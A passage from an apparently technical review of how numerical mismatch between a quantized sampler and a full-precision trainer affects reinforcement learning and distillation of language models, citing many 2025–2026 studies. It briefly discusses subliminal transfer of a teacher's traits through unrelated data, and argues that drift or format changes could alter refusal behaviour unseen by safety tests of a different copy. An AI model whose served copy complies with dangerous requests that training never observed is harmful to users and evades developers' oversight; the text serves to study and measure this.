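Even a consistent offset would have to carry over from the training problems to situations where safety matters. This could possibly happen through subliminal learning. In experiments by Cloud and colleagues, which *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) summarizes, a student model picked up a teacher model's preference for a certain animal through data from which the researchers had removed all references to the animal. According to their theory, under suitable conditions, training on a teacher's outputs moves a student toward the teacher in general if the two started from the same weights. Since a sampler and a trainer are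 about as closely related as two models can be, drift learned on mathematics might, by analogy, bring the trainer closer to the sampler on unrelated prompts too, including any slight difference in how readily the sampler refuses.

That route is uncertain. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, and disappears when training updates the whole model. It also finds that transmission depends strongly on whether the surrounding text is the same when the student is trained and tested. The teachers in these experiments were also deliberately given a preference, whereas a sampler differs from its trainer only by numerical error.

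A fairly simple experiment could test the alignment concern directly. Researchers could train a model for thousands of steps with a constant reward, using a quantized sampler in some runs and an exactly matching one in others, and then compare how often the models refuse harmful requests. A constant reward gives the model nothing to learn, so if refusal rates were consistently higher or consistently lower in the quantized runs, the mismatch would be pushing behavior in one direction.

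## The case that training can absorb the mismatch

Machine learning runs on approximate arithmetic, and the mismatch may be one more approximation that training can tolerate within limits. If so, researchers mainly need to find out how large it can get before training suffers. *Beyond Precision* (2026) treats the mismatch as an optimization problem that a learning-rate schedule can fix. Accepting some mismatch can also save a lot of time, because it allows a faster, less exact sampler. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, cite measurements in which generating the rollouts takes from 70 to more than 90 percent of the time in each training step.

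The best evidence that training can tolerate a range of mismatch comes from on-policy distillation, in which a fixed teacher scores every token the student generates. Yu, Wang and colleagues made the sampler worse until distillation failed, then tried some of the same samplers in reinforcement learning.

### Why a fixed teacher limits the damage

Distillation uses the same update formula as the policy gradient, with a different advantage. If p_T is the teacher's policy and p is the trainer's copy of the student, the advantage of a token is

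Aₜ = log p_T(yₜ | hₜ) − log p(yₜ | hₜ)

In distillation, a token's advantage is positive when the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does. Once the student matches the teacher, every advantage is zero, so the update is zero whether the sampling or the training copy generated the text. In reinforcement learning, a correct response keeps earning its reward however good the model already is, so the updates, and any drift that comes with them, never stop.

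Suppose a teacher gives "so" a probability of 0.70 in the earlier two-token example, while the trainer gives it 0.60 and the sampler 0.58. The advantage is log(0.70/0.60) = 0.154 for "so" and log(0.30/0.40) = −0.288 for "thus". If the trainer wrote its own rollouts, the expected update would be

0.60 × 0.40 × 0.154 + 0.40 × (−0.60) × (−0.288) = 0.106

With the sampler's frequencies, the step is 0.108. The mismatch changes the step's size by 2 percent and does not change its direction. At 0.70 both advantages are zero, so the trainer stops updating. With a constant reward, the same offset moved the trainer from 0.60 to 0.20 in 100 steps.

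Yu and colleagues prove the general version for a single prefix. With the sampler's policy q held fixed, the expected update is the one that minimizes

½ E_q[(log p − log p_T)²]

The sampler determines how much each token counts, but the minimum is at p = p_T for any q. The proof assumes that the system computes the advantage from the trainer's log-probabilities. In the example, the sampler's offset remains after training, so the trainer matches the teacher at 0.70 and the sampler ends at 0.68. If the system used the sampler's log-probabilities instead, the sampler would match the teacher at 0.70 and the trainer would end at about 0.72.

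Distillation from a teacher also protects behavior that a reward based on the final answer doesn't measure, because the teacher provides a target for every token. This protection presumably covers only the kinds of prefixes that occur in training. A student distilled on mathematics gets no direct guidance about dangerous requests.

### The mismatch budget

Yu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter student with a standard BF16 sampler and with 17 altered configurations. Six used quantization, five let the sampler's weights go stale, four added random noise to the sampler's weights, and two combined quantization with staleness. Each run lasted 200 steps, and each step used eight responses to each of eight math problems.

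Each run's score was the KL divergence from student to teacher on 530 held-out math problems, with the standard sampler always generating the responses. Standard training cut this divergence from 0.0965 to 0.0481 nats per token. A run failed if its final divergence was at least 20 percent above the standard result, which would lose about a fifth of the improvement, and the difference was statistically clear. Repeated runs differed by at most 1.5 percent.

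The table shows a selection of the runs, along with results for two reinforcement learning methods that used the same samplers.

| Sampler | Mismatch level in distillation | Change in divergence from teacher | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard BF16 | 0.0008 | reference | reference | reference |
| Weights up to 8 versions old | 0.003 | +0.3% | no result | no result |
| FP8 except first and last layers | 0.010 | −0.5% | broke | held |
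| 4-bit, first layer's KV cache in BF16 | 0.049 | −5.0% | broke | broke |
| Weight noise | 0.097 | +0.3% | broke | broke |
| Stronger weight noise | 0.184 | −0.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Strongest weight noise | 0.39 | +23% (failed) | not tested | not tested |
| FP8 in every layer | 0.64 | +58% (failed) | broke | broke |

Distillation kept its quality at mismatches of up to 0.184 nats per token, more than 200 times the standard level, but lost it at 0.39. Yu and colleagues tested nothing between these two levels, so the limit could be anywhere in that range. They call the tolerable amount the mismatch budget.

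The highest mismatch levels that passed came from artificial noise. The worst quantized sampler that passed had about 60 times the standard level. But the noise test was also demanding because the same noise went into the sampler after every weight copy, so the offset always pointed in the same direction, which is the dangerous case for drift.

The number of bits was a poor guide to the size of the mismatch. On this student, most of the damage from 8-bit formats came from the KV cache of the first layer, where some stored values are unusually large. With vLLM's 8-bit cache, keeping that one layer in BF16 cut the estimated mismatch from 0.52 to 0.0037. A budget measured on one model also cannot simply be applied to another. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama student, FP8 in every layer produced a mismatch of only about 0.01, and training passed. On a 1.5-billion-parameter student, FP8 produced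 a mismatch of 0.36 to 0.39 in the first 100 steps, and the final divergence from the teacher rose by more than 400 percent.

A passing run stayed close to its teacher on mathematics, but the mismatch may still have changed the model in other ways. Yu and colleagues checked whether the student's weights had moved along the direction of the sampler's noise. At a level of 0.097, the weights had moved away from the sampler, and farther than they had along nearly all of 200 random directions, although the divergence from the teacher was within 0.3 percent of the standard run's. In a variant, they added 0.5 to every advantage, which reintroduces the pull toward the sampler, and the weights moved toward it about five times as far. The divergence from the teacher ended 7 percent lower than in the standard run, yet accuracy fell by 2.9 points. Since one measure of mathematical quality can improve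 while the other worsens in the same run, neither is a good guide to whether the model still refuses the same requests.

### Reinforcement learning with the same samplers

The comparison with reinforcement learning used the same 7-billion-parameter model, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. REINFORCE multiplies each update by this raw reward, while GRPO uses group-centered advantages. A run counted as broken if held-out accuracy fell by at least five points, or if response length or entropy collapsed.

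REINFORCE failed at about 12 times the standard mismatch, losing 63 points of accuracy. GRPO still worked at that level but failed at about 60 times the standard mismatch, losing 15 points. These were the lowest levels tested at which each method failed, so the true limits may be lower. REINFORCE failing first fits Marek and Ryabinin's finding that raw 1/0 rewards are the least stable scheme when the sampler keeps receiving new weights.

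Two checks suggest that the kind of advantage explains the difference from distillation. The reinforcement learning runs started with about the same mismatch as the distillation runs, and their weights moved less over the first 100 steps with a standard sampler. When Yu and colleagues removed the drift with score centering, in one test per method, the failures disappeared. REINFORCE's accuracy after 100 steps was 61 points higher than without the correction.

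Even with the standard sampler, neither reinforcement learning method measurably improved accuracy. So the runs can show which combinations break a model, but not how much mismatch a model can tolerate while it is learning well.

### Screening a sampler before training

A full distillation run took up to six hours on eight GPUs, so testing every candidate sampler that way takes a lot of compute. Yu and colleagues propose a quicker admission check for models whose budget is already known.

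1. The candidate sampler writes two responses to each of 16 math problems.
2. The standard BF16 sampler, with the same weights, computes the probability of every token in them.
3. The average difference in log-probability gives an estimate of the mismatch.
4. The estimate is multiplied by a safety margin of 1.5, and the candidate passes if the result is below 0.41 nats per token.

Checking six candidates took 24 minutes on one GPU. Yu and colleagues made eight predictions before the full training runs, five of them based on this check, and all eight were right. But these were easy cases, because every estimate for the 7-billion-parameter student was either below 0.031 or above 0.40, and the dividing line was about 0.27.

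Both safety settings were also too loose. During training, the mismatch of some admitted samplers rose to nearly 1.7 times the estimate, more than the margin allowed. A run later failed at a noise level of 0.39, below the limit of 0.41. Lowering the limit to 0.184 would have left all eight predictions unchanged. The check can reject a bad sampler with little compute, but a developer would still need to monitor the mismatch during training. The check also doesn't measure the mismatch on text unlike the 16 problems, such as conversations in which a user asks for something harmful.

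### Errors from shifted prefixes

A fixed teacher gives training the right target, but mismatch still distorts the updates along the way. Part of the distortion is per-token error, where the sampler and trainer give different probabilities to the next token after the same prefix. The rest is prefix shift, where the sampler reaches different prefixes than the trainer would. In the Qwen3-8B example, the sampler sampled "that" where the trainer gave a higher probability to a colon, so every later token followed a prefix that the trainer would have been less likely to produce. Reweighting "that" by its own importance ratio does not correct the later tokens for this shift.

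To measure both parts, Yu and colleagues collected four responses to each of 64 problems from several samplers and computed the exact expected update at every prefix. They compared a noise level of 0.097, which passes in training, with the level that fails, 0.39. They measured sizes before any training, relative to the undistorted update.

| Source of error | Passing noise level | Failing noise level | Growth |
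|---|---|---|---|
| Different next-token probabilities | 0.198 | 0.417 | 2.1 times |
| Different prefixes | 0.098 | 0.517 | 5.3 times |

The exact factors depend on the order of the split. Prefix shift grew faster in every version for the untrained student, but in only one version after 200 steps of training, so the result is best supported for the start of training.

Reweighting whole responses would address the shift, but it is impractical for long responses. For responses averaging about 7,500 tokens, Yu and colleagues estimate that even with their weakest noise, it would take about 10²⁷ responses to provide as much information as one properly drawn response. For a standard BF16 sampler, at 0.0008 nats per token, the same estimate is about 400 responses. The per-token corrections did not help in their distillation runs. One of them, truncated importance sampling, raised the divergence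 from the teacher by 7 percent at the 0.097 level.

The distortion also grows relative to the update as training goes on. At a mismatch of 0.2, it was 0.93 times the size of the update for the untrained student and 1.88 times after 200 steps. The distortion itself had shrunk, as the theory predicts, but the update had shrunk faster because the student was closer to the teacher.

### Eight-bit and four-bit reinforcement learning

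Most developers who want faster rollouts are doing reinforcement learning, which has no teacher to set a stopping point. *FP8-RL*, by engineers at NVIDIA, reports that an 8-bit sampler can work if the trainer corrects for the mismatch. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with responses of up to 20,000 tokens, and multiplied each token's update by its importance ratio, capped at 2. With this correction, accuracy, reward and response length closely followed a BF16 run, and the sampler was 10 to 20 percent faster. Accuracy was noticeably lower when they left the correction out.

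The engineers also trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with the correction, once with the FP8 sampler and once with the BF16 sampler. The two runs again matched in accuracy, and the speedup was 30 to 50 percent. However, the mismatch grew during both runs, as it did for Dong and colleagues. Matching accuracy is weaker evidence of stability when the mismatch is still rising at the end of training than when it is steady.

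*QeRL* (2025), from NVIDIA and several universities, goes further and argues that quantization noise can improve training. Rounding to 4 bits flattens the model's token probabilities, so it tries less likely tokens more often, and this extra exploration may uncover better ways to solve a problem. The method freezes the 4-bit weights and trains only the weights that LoRA adds. It can also add random noise that shrinks during training.

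On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 83.3 percent, compared with 76.1 percent for LoRA on 16-bit weights. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the scores were 88.5 and 88.1, and the added noise raised the first to 90.8. But with two other 4-bit formats, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 85.0 and 86.4, below the 16-bit result. Rounding noise therefore doesn't always help, and whether it does seems to depend on the form of the noise.

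*QeRL* also does not test a gap between two copies. It uses the same 4-bit weights to generate the responses and to compute the probabilities for the update, which removes the main source of mismatch. The results show that a model can learn well with coarse weights when both programs share them, but not whether training can absorb the mismatch between a 4-bit sampler and a 16-bit trainer. A flatter distribution is also a change in behavior, which is welcome in mathematics because a checker rejects the wrong answers.

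### Runs that diverged

These results contrast with Microsoft AI's (2026) experience with MAI-Thinking-1, a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters. Early in the development of its reinforcement learning software, small numerical discrepancies between sampler and trainer sometimes accumulated until a run diverged. Returning to a checkpoint from before the collapse often didn't help, because the instability had already entered the weights many steps earlier.

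The developers recovered by collecting about a million responses from the failed run and fine-tuning an earlier version of the model on them. They then resumed reinforcement learning from the fine-tuned model. Their success fits the argument about fixed targets, because the collected responses, like a fixed teacher, don't change as the student trains.

They also reduced the mismatch by running both the sampler and the trainer in BF16, which gave smaller gaps and more stable training than the lower-precision formats they tried. The trainer reused the sampler's choice of experts and excluded the same unlikely tokens as the sampler. Collapses became less frequent as they made these and other improvements. The divergences happened before these fixes, so they don't show that careful BF16 training fails. Staleness may also have contributed, since the final setup accepted rollouts up to 40 gradient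 steps old.

As responses got longer, the model began to mix foreign words into its reasoning, and this coincided with spikes in the mismatch. One of the developers' remedies was to add a reward for keeping the reasoning in English. The numerical problem therefore affected a visible trait of the model through the developers' response to it, without any need for drift.

*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a similar approach to prevention. The same engine and weights are used for sampling and training, both sides compute the logits in 32 bits, and the trainer replays the expert choices recorded during sampling. A small gap remains because the two sides use different kernels. Such systems rely on a small gap being safe. Ke and colleagues provide some support for this, since they found that training can be stable when only some of the rounding matches.

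The results may be reconcilable if mild drift needs more steps to show. This is an inference, and the evidence is mixed. Distillation with the strongest noise passed at step 100 and failed at step 200, but its divergence from the teacher rose only from 19.5 to 23 percent above standard, crossing the 20 percent threshold. At 0.097 and 0.184, the gap did not widen between the two checkpoints. The Microsoft runs also differed from the distillation runs in method, architecture, response length and staleness, any of which could explain the different outcome.

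A direct test would train the same model by reinforcement learning at several mismatch levels, with the sampler using the current weights at every step, and record when each run breaks. For small gaps, the mismatch level grows with the square of the offset between the two copies, so cutting the level to a quarter halves the offset. If a run breaks after drifting a certain distance, then under the drift argument this cut should roughly double the number of steps before failure when the offset keeps its direction, and roughly quadruple it when the direction varies at random.

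REINFORCE broke within 200 steps at 12 times the standard level. By this reasoning, a run with an ordinary BF16 sampler would break by about step 700 if the offset is constant and by about step 2,400 if it is random. If such a run stayed healthy well past both points, the case that reinforcement learning really can tolerate the mismatch would be much stronger.

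## The case that the acting copy is the one to optimize

The trainer's copy never acts, but corrections such as importance ratios treat its policy as the real model and the sampler as a flawed source of data for it. On this view, a correction succeeds if the trainer gets, on average, the same update it would have got from its own responses. Even an unbiased update may therefore improve the wrong policy.

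### The deployment gap

Qi and colleagues call this problem the deployment gap and distinguish it from the biased gradient. With p again the trainer's policy and q the sampler's, a set of weights θ has two expected rewards:

J_p(θ) = E_p[R(y)]

J_q(θ) = E_q[R(y)]

The first averages the reward R over responses y that the trainer would generate, and the second averages it over responses that the sampler generates. The weights that maximize one don't necessarily maximize the other.

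For example, suppose a model has only two weights, a and b, and a question has one right answer and one wrong one. The right answer's logit exceeds the wrong one's by a + b. The trainer uses the weights as they are, while the sampler first rounds each to a whole number.

| Weights | Trainer's logit | Trainer's chance of a right answer | Sampler's logit | Sampler's chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
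| X: a = 1.4, b = 1.4 | 2.8 | 0.943 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.881 |
| Y: a = 1.6, b = 0.6 | 2.2 | 0.900 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0.953 |

If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, X is the better choice in the trainer and Y is better in the sampler.

Reweighting cannot change this, because it is meant to recover the trainer's objective from the sampler's responses. With weights X, the sampler answers correctly with probability 0.881, and the importance ratio for the right answer is 0.943/0.881. The average reweighted reward is the product of the two, 0.943. For Y it is 0.900. A method that relied on these figures would choose X, even though the sampler's probability of answering correctly is 0.072 lower with X than with Y. A more exact correction would lead the method to choose X more reliably.

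Real formats round far less coarsely than this, so it takes experiments to tell whether the gap matters in practice. Qi and colleagues tried several corrections in BF16, and training collapsed with all but one, which reweights whole responses and discards those with extreme ratios. With that correction, the model reached 95 percent accuracy on the training problems and 34 percent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 99 and 39 percent when trained in FP16. They attribute the shortfall to the deployment gap. But the corrected run also learned slowly, because ratios for whole responses vary so much, and the slow learning could explain some or all of the shortfall.

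### Accepting updates only if the sampler benefits

Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, build a training method around the sampler's objective. They split the sampler's improvement in one update into three parts:

J(q_new) − J(q_old) = [J(q_new) − J(p_new)] + [J(p_new) − J(p_old)] + [J(p_old) − J(q_old)]

The middle bracket is the trainer's improvement, which ordinary training is meant to increase. The first and last brackets compare the sampler and the trainer at the same weights, after and before the update respectively. In the example, an update from Y to X gives −0.062 + 0.043 − 0.053 = −0.072, so the sampler gets worse although the trainer gets better.

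Their method adds a check after each update.

1. The trainer computes an update with capped importance ratios and copies the new weights into the sampler.
2. The sampler answers a set of validation problems, and the trainer computes its own probabilities for those answers.
3. The system estimates the first bracket. If the estimate is clearly negative, both programs return to the previous weights.

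The estimate is the average of each answer's importance ratio times its advantage, with the sign flipped. It is negative when the trainer gives the better answers more probability than the sampler does, so some of the trainer's gain is missing from the sampler. With weights X, it is −0.062, which equals the first bracket exactly. For long responses, Liang and colleagues use an average ratio per token, so the estimate is only a warning sign. They do not guarantee that the sampler improves at every step.

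With an FP8 sampler, the method raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 64.4 to 66.7 percent for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and from 50.9 to 54.0 percent for a 1.7-billion-parameter one. The ordinary runs eventually deteriorated, but the runs that used the method did not. A control run that undid updates at random still collapsed, even though it discarded more of them (67 percent) than a run that used the check (53.5 percent). The estimate therefore seems to identify harmful updates. But the check needs good updates to choose from, since the larger model reached only 62.8 percent without the importance ratios in step 1. *EPRO* (2026) pursues the same objective without undoing updates, by training on a differentiable estimate of the sampler's policy.

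Liang and colleagues assume that the policy that writes the rollouts is also the one people will use. In many systems it isn't.

### Rewarded, tested and served copies

Up to three copies of a model matter here. The trainer's copy receives the updates, the sampler's copy produces the outputs that are rewarded, and the served copy answers users. The table assumes that developers safety-test the version they intend to serve or publish.

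| Set-up | Copy that earned the rewards | Copy tested for safety | Copy that acts after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 trainer, FP8 sampler, BF16 service | FP8 | BF16 | BF16 |
| The same 8-bit or 4-bit format throughout | low-bit | low-bit | low-bit |
| Open weights that users quantize later | the developer's sampler | the developer's published version | the user's version |

Xi, Ruan and colleagues (2026) report in *Jet-RL* that many training frameworks support pairing a BF16 trainer with an FP8 sampler. If the developer then serves the model in BF16, the served copy is probably closer to the trainer than to the sampler. In that case it would be a mistake to optimize the FP8 copy instead of using a correction that recovers the trainer's objective. Such a correction can work well, at least in short runs. When Li and colleagues added one to their 40-step runs with an FP8 sampler, the resulting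 model differed from an on-policy model no more than two independent on-policy runs differed from each other. But the FP8 copy is the one that acts during agent training, and a safety test of the BF16 copy doesn't cover it.

Using one format throughout removes most of these differences, but a format's name does not fully specify the arithmetic. *Towards Blackwell-Native 8-bit and 4-bit RL* (2026), from the open-source group LMSYS, describes software that can use a faster, approximate calculation when it rounds numbers to 4 bits. LMSYS considers this approximation reasonable for serving users but turns it off for reinforcement learning, where the sampler's rounding should match the trainer's bit for bit. A served copy could therefore differ slightly from the rewarded one even if both use the same 4-bit format.

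When a developer releases a model's weights, other people can choose the numerical format it runs in, and the developer cannot test every copy they might create. According to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*, the large open model Inkling comes in BF16 and in NVFP4, a 4-bit format from Nvidia. FriendliAI lists a version of the smaller Inkling-Small that rounds the published BF16 expert weights to another 4-bit format, MXFP4. NVFP4 uses one scaling factor for every 16 numbers and MXFP4 uses one for every 32, so they round the same weights differently. LMSYS's server can also convert a 16-bit mixture-of-experts model to 4 bits if the user adds one option to the launch command.

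Choosing the highest available precision doesn't necessarily recover the copy that training optimized. In LMSYS's *Squeezing 1TB Model Rollout into a Single H200* (2026), the trainer simulated 4-bit rounding while the sampler ran the same weights in BF16, and the two disagreed significantly more than when both rounded to 4 bits. LMSYS explains that training had adjusted the weights to compensate for the rounding, so without the rounding, that compensation became an error. The same happens with weights Y. Rounding raises their logit from 2.2 to 3, so running them without it lowers the chance of a right answer from 0.953 to 0.900.

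Which copy is rewarded also limits which failures training can correct. Suppose developers reward a model for refusing dangerous requests until the sampler refuses every time. Every group-centered advantage on those requests is then zero, so the reward provides no further training signal on them. If a served copy still complies one time in a thousand because it rounds differently, that failure never appears in a rollout, so no update can target it. This is an inference from how the updates work, since Qi and colleagues and Liang and colleagues both trained on mathematics.

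### Training in the arithmetic that will act

If a developer knows which format the model will run in, the trainer can use that format to compute its probabilities. But rounding has no useful gradient. In the example, raising a from 1.40 to 1.41 doesn't change the sampler, while raising it past 1.5 makes the logit jump by 1.

Quantization-aware training solves this by keeping a finer master copy of the weights, which preserves small changes until they add up to one that the sampler can represent. The trainer rounds the master weights, computes the output from the rounded values, and computes the update as if rounding had changed nothing, a shortcut called the straight-through estimator. Starting from X, the sampler's chance of a right answer is 0.881, so each expected update raises both master weights by 0.881 × 0.119, or 0.105, times the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.1, both weights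 pass 1.5 after ten steps and round to 2, which raises the sampler's chance to 0.982.

*QaRL* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to reinforcement learning. The trainer keeps its master weights in BF16 and rounds them, usually to 4 bits, each time it computes token probabilities. It performs the low-bit multiplications instead of simulating them, and passes the same rounded weights to the sampler. Only the backward pass, which computes the update, runs in full precision. The trainer and sampler still use different kernels, so Gu and colleagues correct the remaining gap with importance ratios.

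Jet-RL does much the same in 8 bits. Xi and colleagues require every number in the sampler's calculation to have the same precision and rounding group as in the trainer's forward pass, which computes the probabilities. The master weights stay in BF16, but the backward pass also uses 8-bit multiplications. The table gives average benchmark accuracy in percent. The two studies used different sets of benchmarks, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

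| Model | BF16 in both programs | Low-bit sampler, BF16 trainer | Low-bit forward pass in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, 4-bit, Qwen3-8B-Base | 51.8 | 43.9 | 48.9 |
| Gu and colleagues, 4-bit, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 52.1 | 45.7 | 51.2 |
| Xi and colleagues, 8-bit, Llama3.1-8B | 23.2 | 13.0 | 25.2 |
| Xi and colleagues, 8-bit, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9 | did not converge | 55.9 |
| Xi and colleagues, 8-bit, Qwen3-8B-Base, responses up to 16,000 tokens | 64.0 | did not converge | 61.3 |

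Using the same low-bit format in both programs recovered most of the lost accuracy while keeping much of the speed. Gu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model 1.3 times as fast as in BF16, compared with 1.4 times when they quantized only the sampler. Jet-RL's shorter training steps gave an 8-billion-parameter model a 16 percent overall speedup.

These gains don't show how much of the problem was the deployment gap. Training in one format removes both the gap and the biased gradient, so either could have caused the poor results in the middle column. The correction in *FP8-RL* was enough to match BF16 accuracy, so much of the 8-bit damage probably comes from the gradient. Gu and colleagues also changed the update rule. Their quantized models sometimes produced repetitive, garbled text, and the new rule drops whole responses whose ratios are extreme. When they kept the matching formats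 but used an existing rule, training became unstable on smaller models.

Correcting the gradient seems to be less effective at 4 bits, where *QUADS* argues that importance ratios alone are not enough. Mak, Golestan and colleagues (2026), in *HiFloat4 Format for End-To-End Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Large Language Models*, ran both the sampler and the trainer in 4 bits, then gave only the trainer more precision. Accuracy fell below that of the all-4-bit run, so agreement between the copies mattered more than the quality of the trainer's arithmetic. Mak and colleagues then added a small correction to the sampler's multiplications, which cut the accuracy gap to BF16 training from 4.9 to 1.1 percent.

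Thinking Machines Lab's *End-to-End 4-Bit Training*, from November 2026, extends the approach to all of training. The company used the same numerical settings for its model Inkling 2 Small from the start of pretraining to the last reinforcement learning rollout. The forward pass uses NVFP4 in the expert layers, which hold most of the weights in models of this type. The backward pass uses an 8-bit format and rounds values up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely, to avoid a consistent bias. If the nearest available values are 3 and 4, it rounds 3.2 to 3 80% of the time and to 4 otherwise, so the average stays at 3.2.

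In the company's largest jobs, pretraining was 8 percent faster this way than in 8-bit, and reinforcement learning was 20 percent faster. The method also lets the company deliver a 4-bit model without calibration, the usual step of adjusting a finished model to a coarser format. Users then receive essentially the same model that was rewarded in training, unless they convert it again.

Matching formats still leaves small differences between kernels, but developers can remove those too. *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that vLLM and a trainer gave bit-for-bit identical probabilities for every token sampled from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This slowed the sampler's text generation by 8.7 percent. When p and q are identical, the trainer's and sampler's objectives are the same function, and a deployment gap can arise only if the server uses different arithmetic.

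### How much the choice of copy can cost

Weights that are best in one arithmetic might be almost as good in another. If so, the deployment gap is real but unimportant. A rearrangement of Liang and colleagues' formula shows when this must be true. Let X be the weights that are best in the trainer and Y the weights that are best in the acting copy, whose policy is q. Then

J_q(Y) − J_q(X) = [J_q(Y) − J_p(Y)] + [J_p(Y) − J_p(X)] + [J_p(X) − J_q(X)]

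The left side is the drop in score from optimizing the wrong copy. The middle bracket can't be positive, because X is best in the trainer, so the drop is at most the sum of the other two brackets, each of which compares two copies of the same weights. In the example, that limit is 0.053 + 0.062 = 0.115, and the actual drop is 0.072. If the copies always scored within one percentage point of each other, optimizing the wrong one could lower the score by at most two points.

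On mathematics, the differences are often that small. Before any training, Qi and colleagues ran a 1.5-billion-parameter model in three formats. It scored 29.9 percent on the AIME problems in BF16, 30.9 in FP16 and 28.4 in 32 bits. On an easier competition, the scores were within a point of each other. Differences this small could easily be chance, and the most precise format did not do best. LMSYS, in its work on Nvidia's newer chips, trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model in BF16 and in five 8-bit and 4-bit configurations. The reward curves nearly overlapped, although every low-bit run kept the final 15 percent of layers in BF16.

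The same limit applies to refusals if R is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, but then refusal rates have to differ only slightly. Similar mathematics scores don't show that they do, and measurements of how quantization changes safety behavior are separate evidence.

To measure how much the choice of copy matters, researchers could train one model with BF16 in both the sampling and training programs, and another with the same 4-bit forward pass in both, so that neither has a badly biased gradient. They could then score each model in both formats. For a model that will act in 4 bits, the important comparison is between their 4-bit scores. If the model trained in 4 bits refuses dangerous requests more reliably, by more than the variation between repeated runs, the choice of copy matters for safety. If the two are indistinguishable, the developer can train in BF16 and quantize afterward.

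LMSYS's reward curves give two of the four scores for mathematics, namely each model's score in its own format. They do not show how the BF16-trained model would have done in 4 bits, and without that score we can't tell whether 4-bit training had any benefit besides speed.

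## Is numerical error alone enough to make training fail?

Numerical error alone is enough to make training fail in some recipes. Three groups have trained the same model both with an ordinary sampler and with one that matched the trainer bit for bit. In each study, the ordinary run improved for a while and then deteriorated, while the matched run stayed stable. These experiments came late because exact agreement is hard to achieve, and without it researchers can't easily tell whether rounding error or something else ruined a run.

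### Why the cause was hard to isolate

Training collapses with different causes look much alike. A learning rate that is too high, a scorer that the model can exploit, stale rollouts and badly tuned clipping can all make the reward climb for a while and then drop, often with a sudden jump in update size.

In *When Speed Kills Stability*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) describe running into this problem while training Qwen3-14B-Base to use software tools as it reasons. Each step used 1,024 responses. In some runs the trainer made one update from all of them, and in others it made a separate update from each group of 256. Splitting the batch introduces a little staleness, because after the first update the trainer's weights are newer than those used to generate the remaining responses. Both kinds of run failed, and the usual remedies didn't help. Because the one-update runs failed without any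 staleness, Liu and colleagues suspected the mismatch between the two programs. The four failed runs could not confirm this, since none had a comparison run without the mismatch.

A cleaner comparison needs two runs that differ only in the sampler's arithmetic, with the same model, problems, scorer, learning rate and update rule. Making a single update per batch also helps, because it rules out staleness and means clipping has no effect.

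### Runs with an exactly matching sampler

In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, Zhong, Ling and colleagues (2026) built a sampler called VeXact to test this. It generates text with the trainer's own model code and batch-invariant kernels, so its log-probabilities equal the trainer's to the last bit. They compared VeXact with vLLM, using REINFORCE with one update per batch.

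The larger test trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on competition mathematics. With vLLM, the run improved until about step 280. Its training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on the 2024 AIME fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the training reward reached 0.753 and the AIME score 0.534. Training a dense 1.7-billion-parameter model was also much less stable with vLLM.

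In *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026) repeated the 30-billion-parameter comparison with a different trainer, Megatron, and a different way of matching the programs. Most of the discrepancy in their system arose because the sampler and the trainer split sums across chips differently. Where possible, their software has each chip compute complete outputs, so there are no partial sums to combine. Elsewhere it converts the partial sums to integers before adding them, because integers add up to the same total in any order. With these changes, the two programs' results never differed over 300 steps and 16.6 billion tokens, whereas in the ordinary run they differed on 88 percent of tokens.

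| Study | Ordinary run before its fall, AIME 2024 | Ordinary run after its fall | Matched run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.067 | 0.534 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 0.343 | 0.022 | 0.367 |

The two matched runs ended with very different scores, so scores are comparable only within a row. But the contrast between ordinary and matched runs appears in both rows, even though the trainer and the method of matching differed between them. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes another exactly matched system, built with the trainer TorchTitan and tried on Qwen3-1.7B.

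The damage in Zhu and colleagues' ordinary run began well before the collapse. For the first 120 steps, the ordinary and matched runs were almost indistinguishable. From step 121 to step 220, the ordinary run solved between 0.7 and 1.8 percentage points fewer problems than the matched run in every 20-step window. It then collapsed, dropping from about 70 percent of answers correct to 11 percent. For alignment, the middle period may matter more than the collapse, because a developer would throw away a collapsed model but might well keep one that scores a point lower. It is unknown whether such a model also behaves differently outside mathematics.

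Their measurements also help explain why such a small gap can matter. They compared the gap on each token with how much a single update changes that token's log-probability. For tokens about which the model was equally uncertain, the typical gap was 65 to 96 percent of the typical change. The gap is only a few percent in probability, but one training step doesn't change the probability of most tokens by much more.

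An 8-bit sampler can harm training sooner. Li and colleagues' uncorrected FP8 runs ended about 20 percentage points below on-policy training after only 40 steps. The sampler received new weights after every step, so the mismatch was entirely numerical. Accuracy still rose from 8 percent, so numerical error held back learning but didn't stop it. When the sampler instead ran in BF16 and kept its initial weights for all 40 steps, the model ended at 0.2 percent, worse than before training. Staleness on that scale is far more harmful than FP8 error, which is one reason staleness was easy to blame for every failure.

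### Two ways to supply the old probability

REINFORCE is convenient for an experiment, but many developers use GRPO, often with several updates per batch. GRPO multiplies each token's advantage by a ratio, r, which is the token's current probability in the trainer divided by its probability when the batch began. The quantity it maximizes for each token is

min(r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

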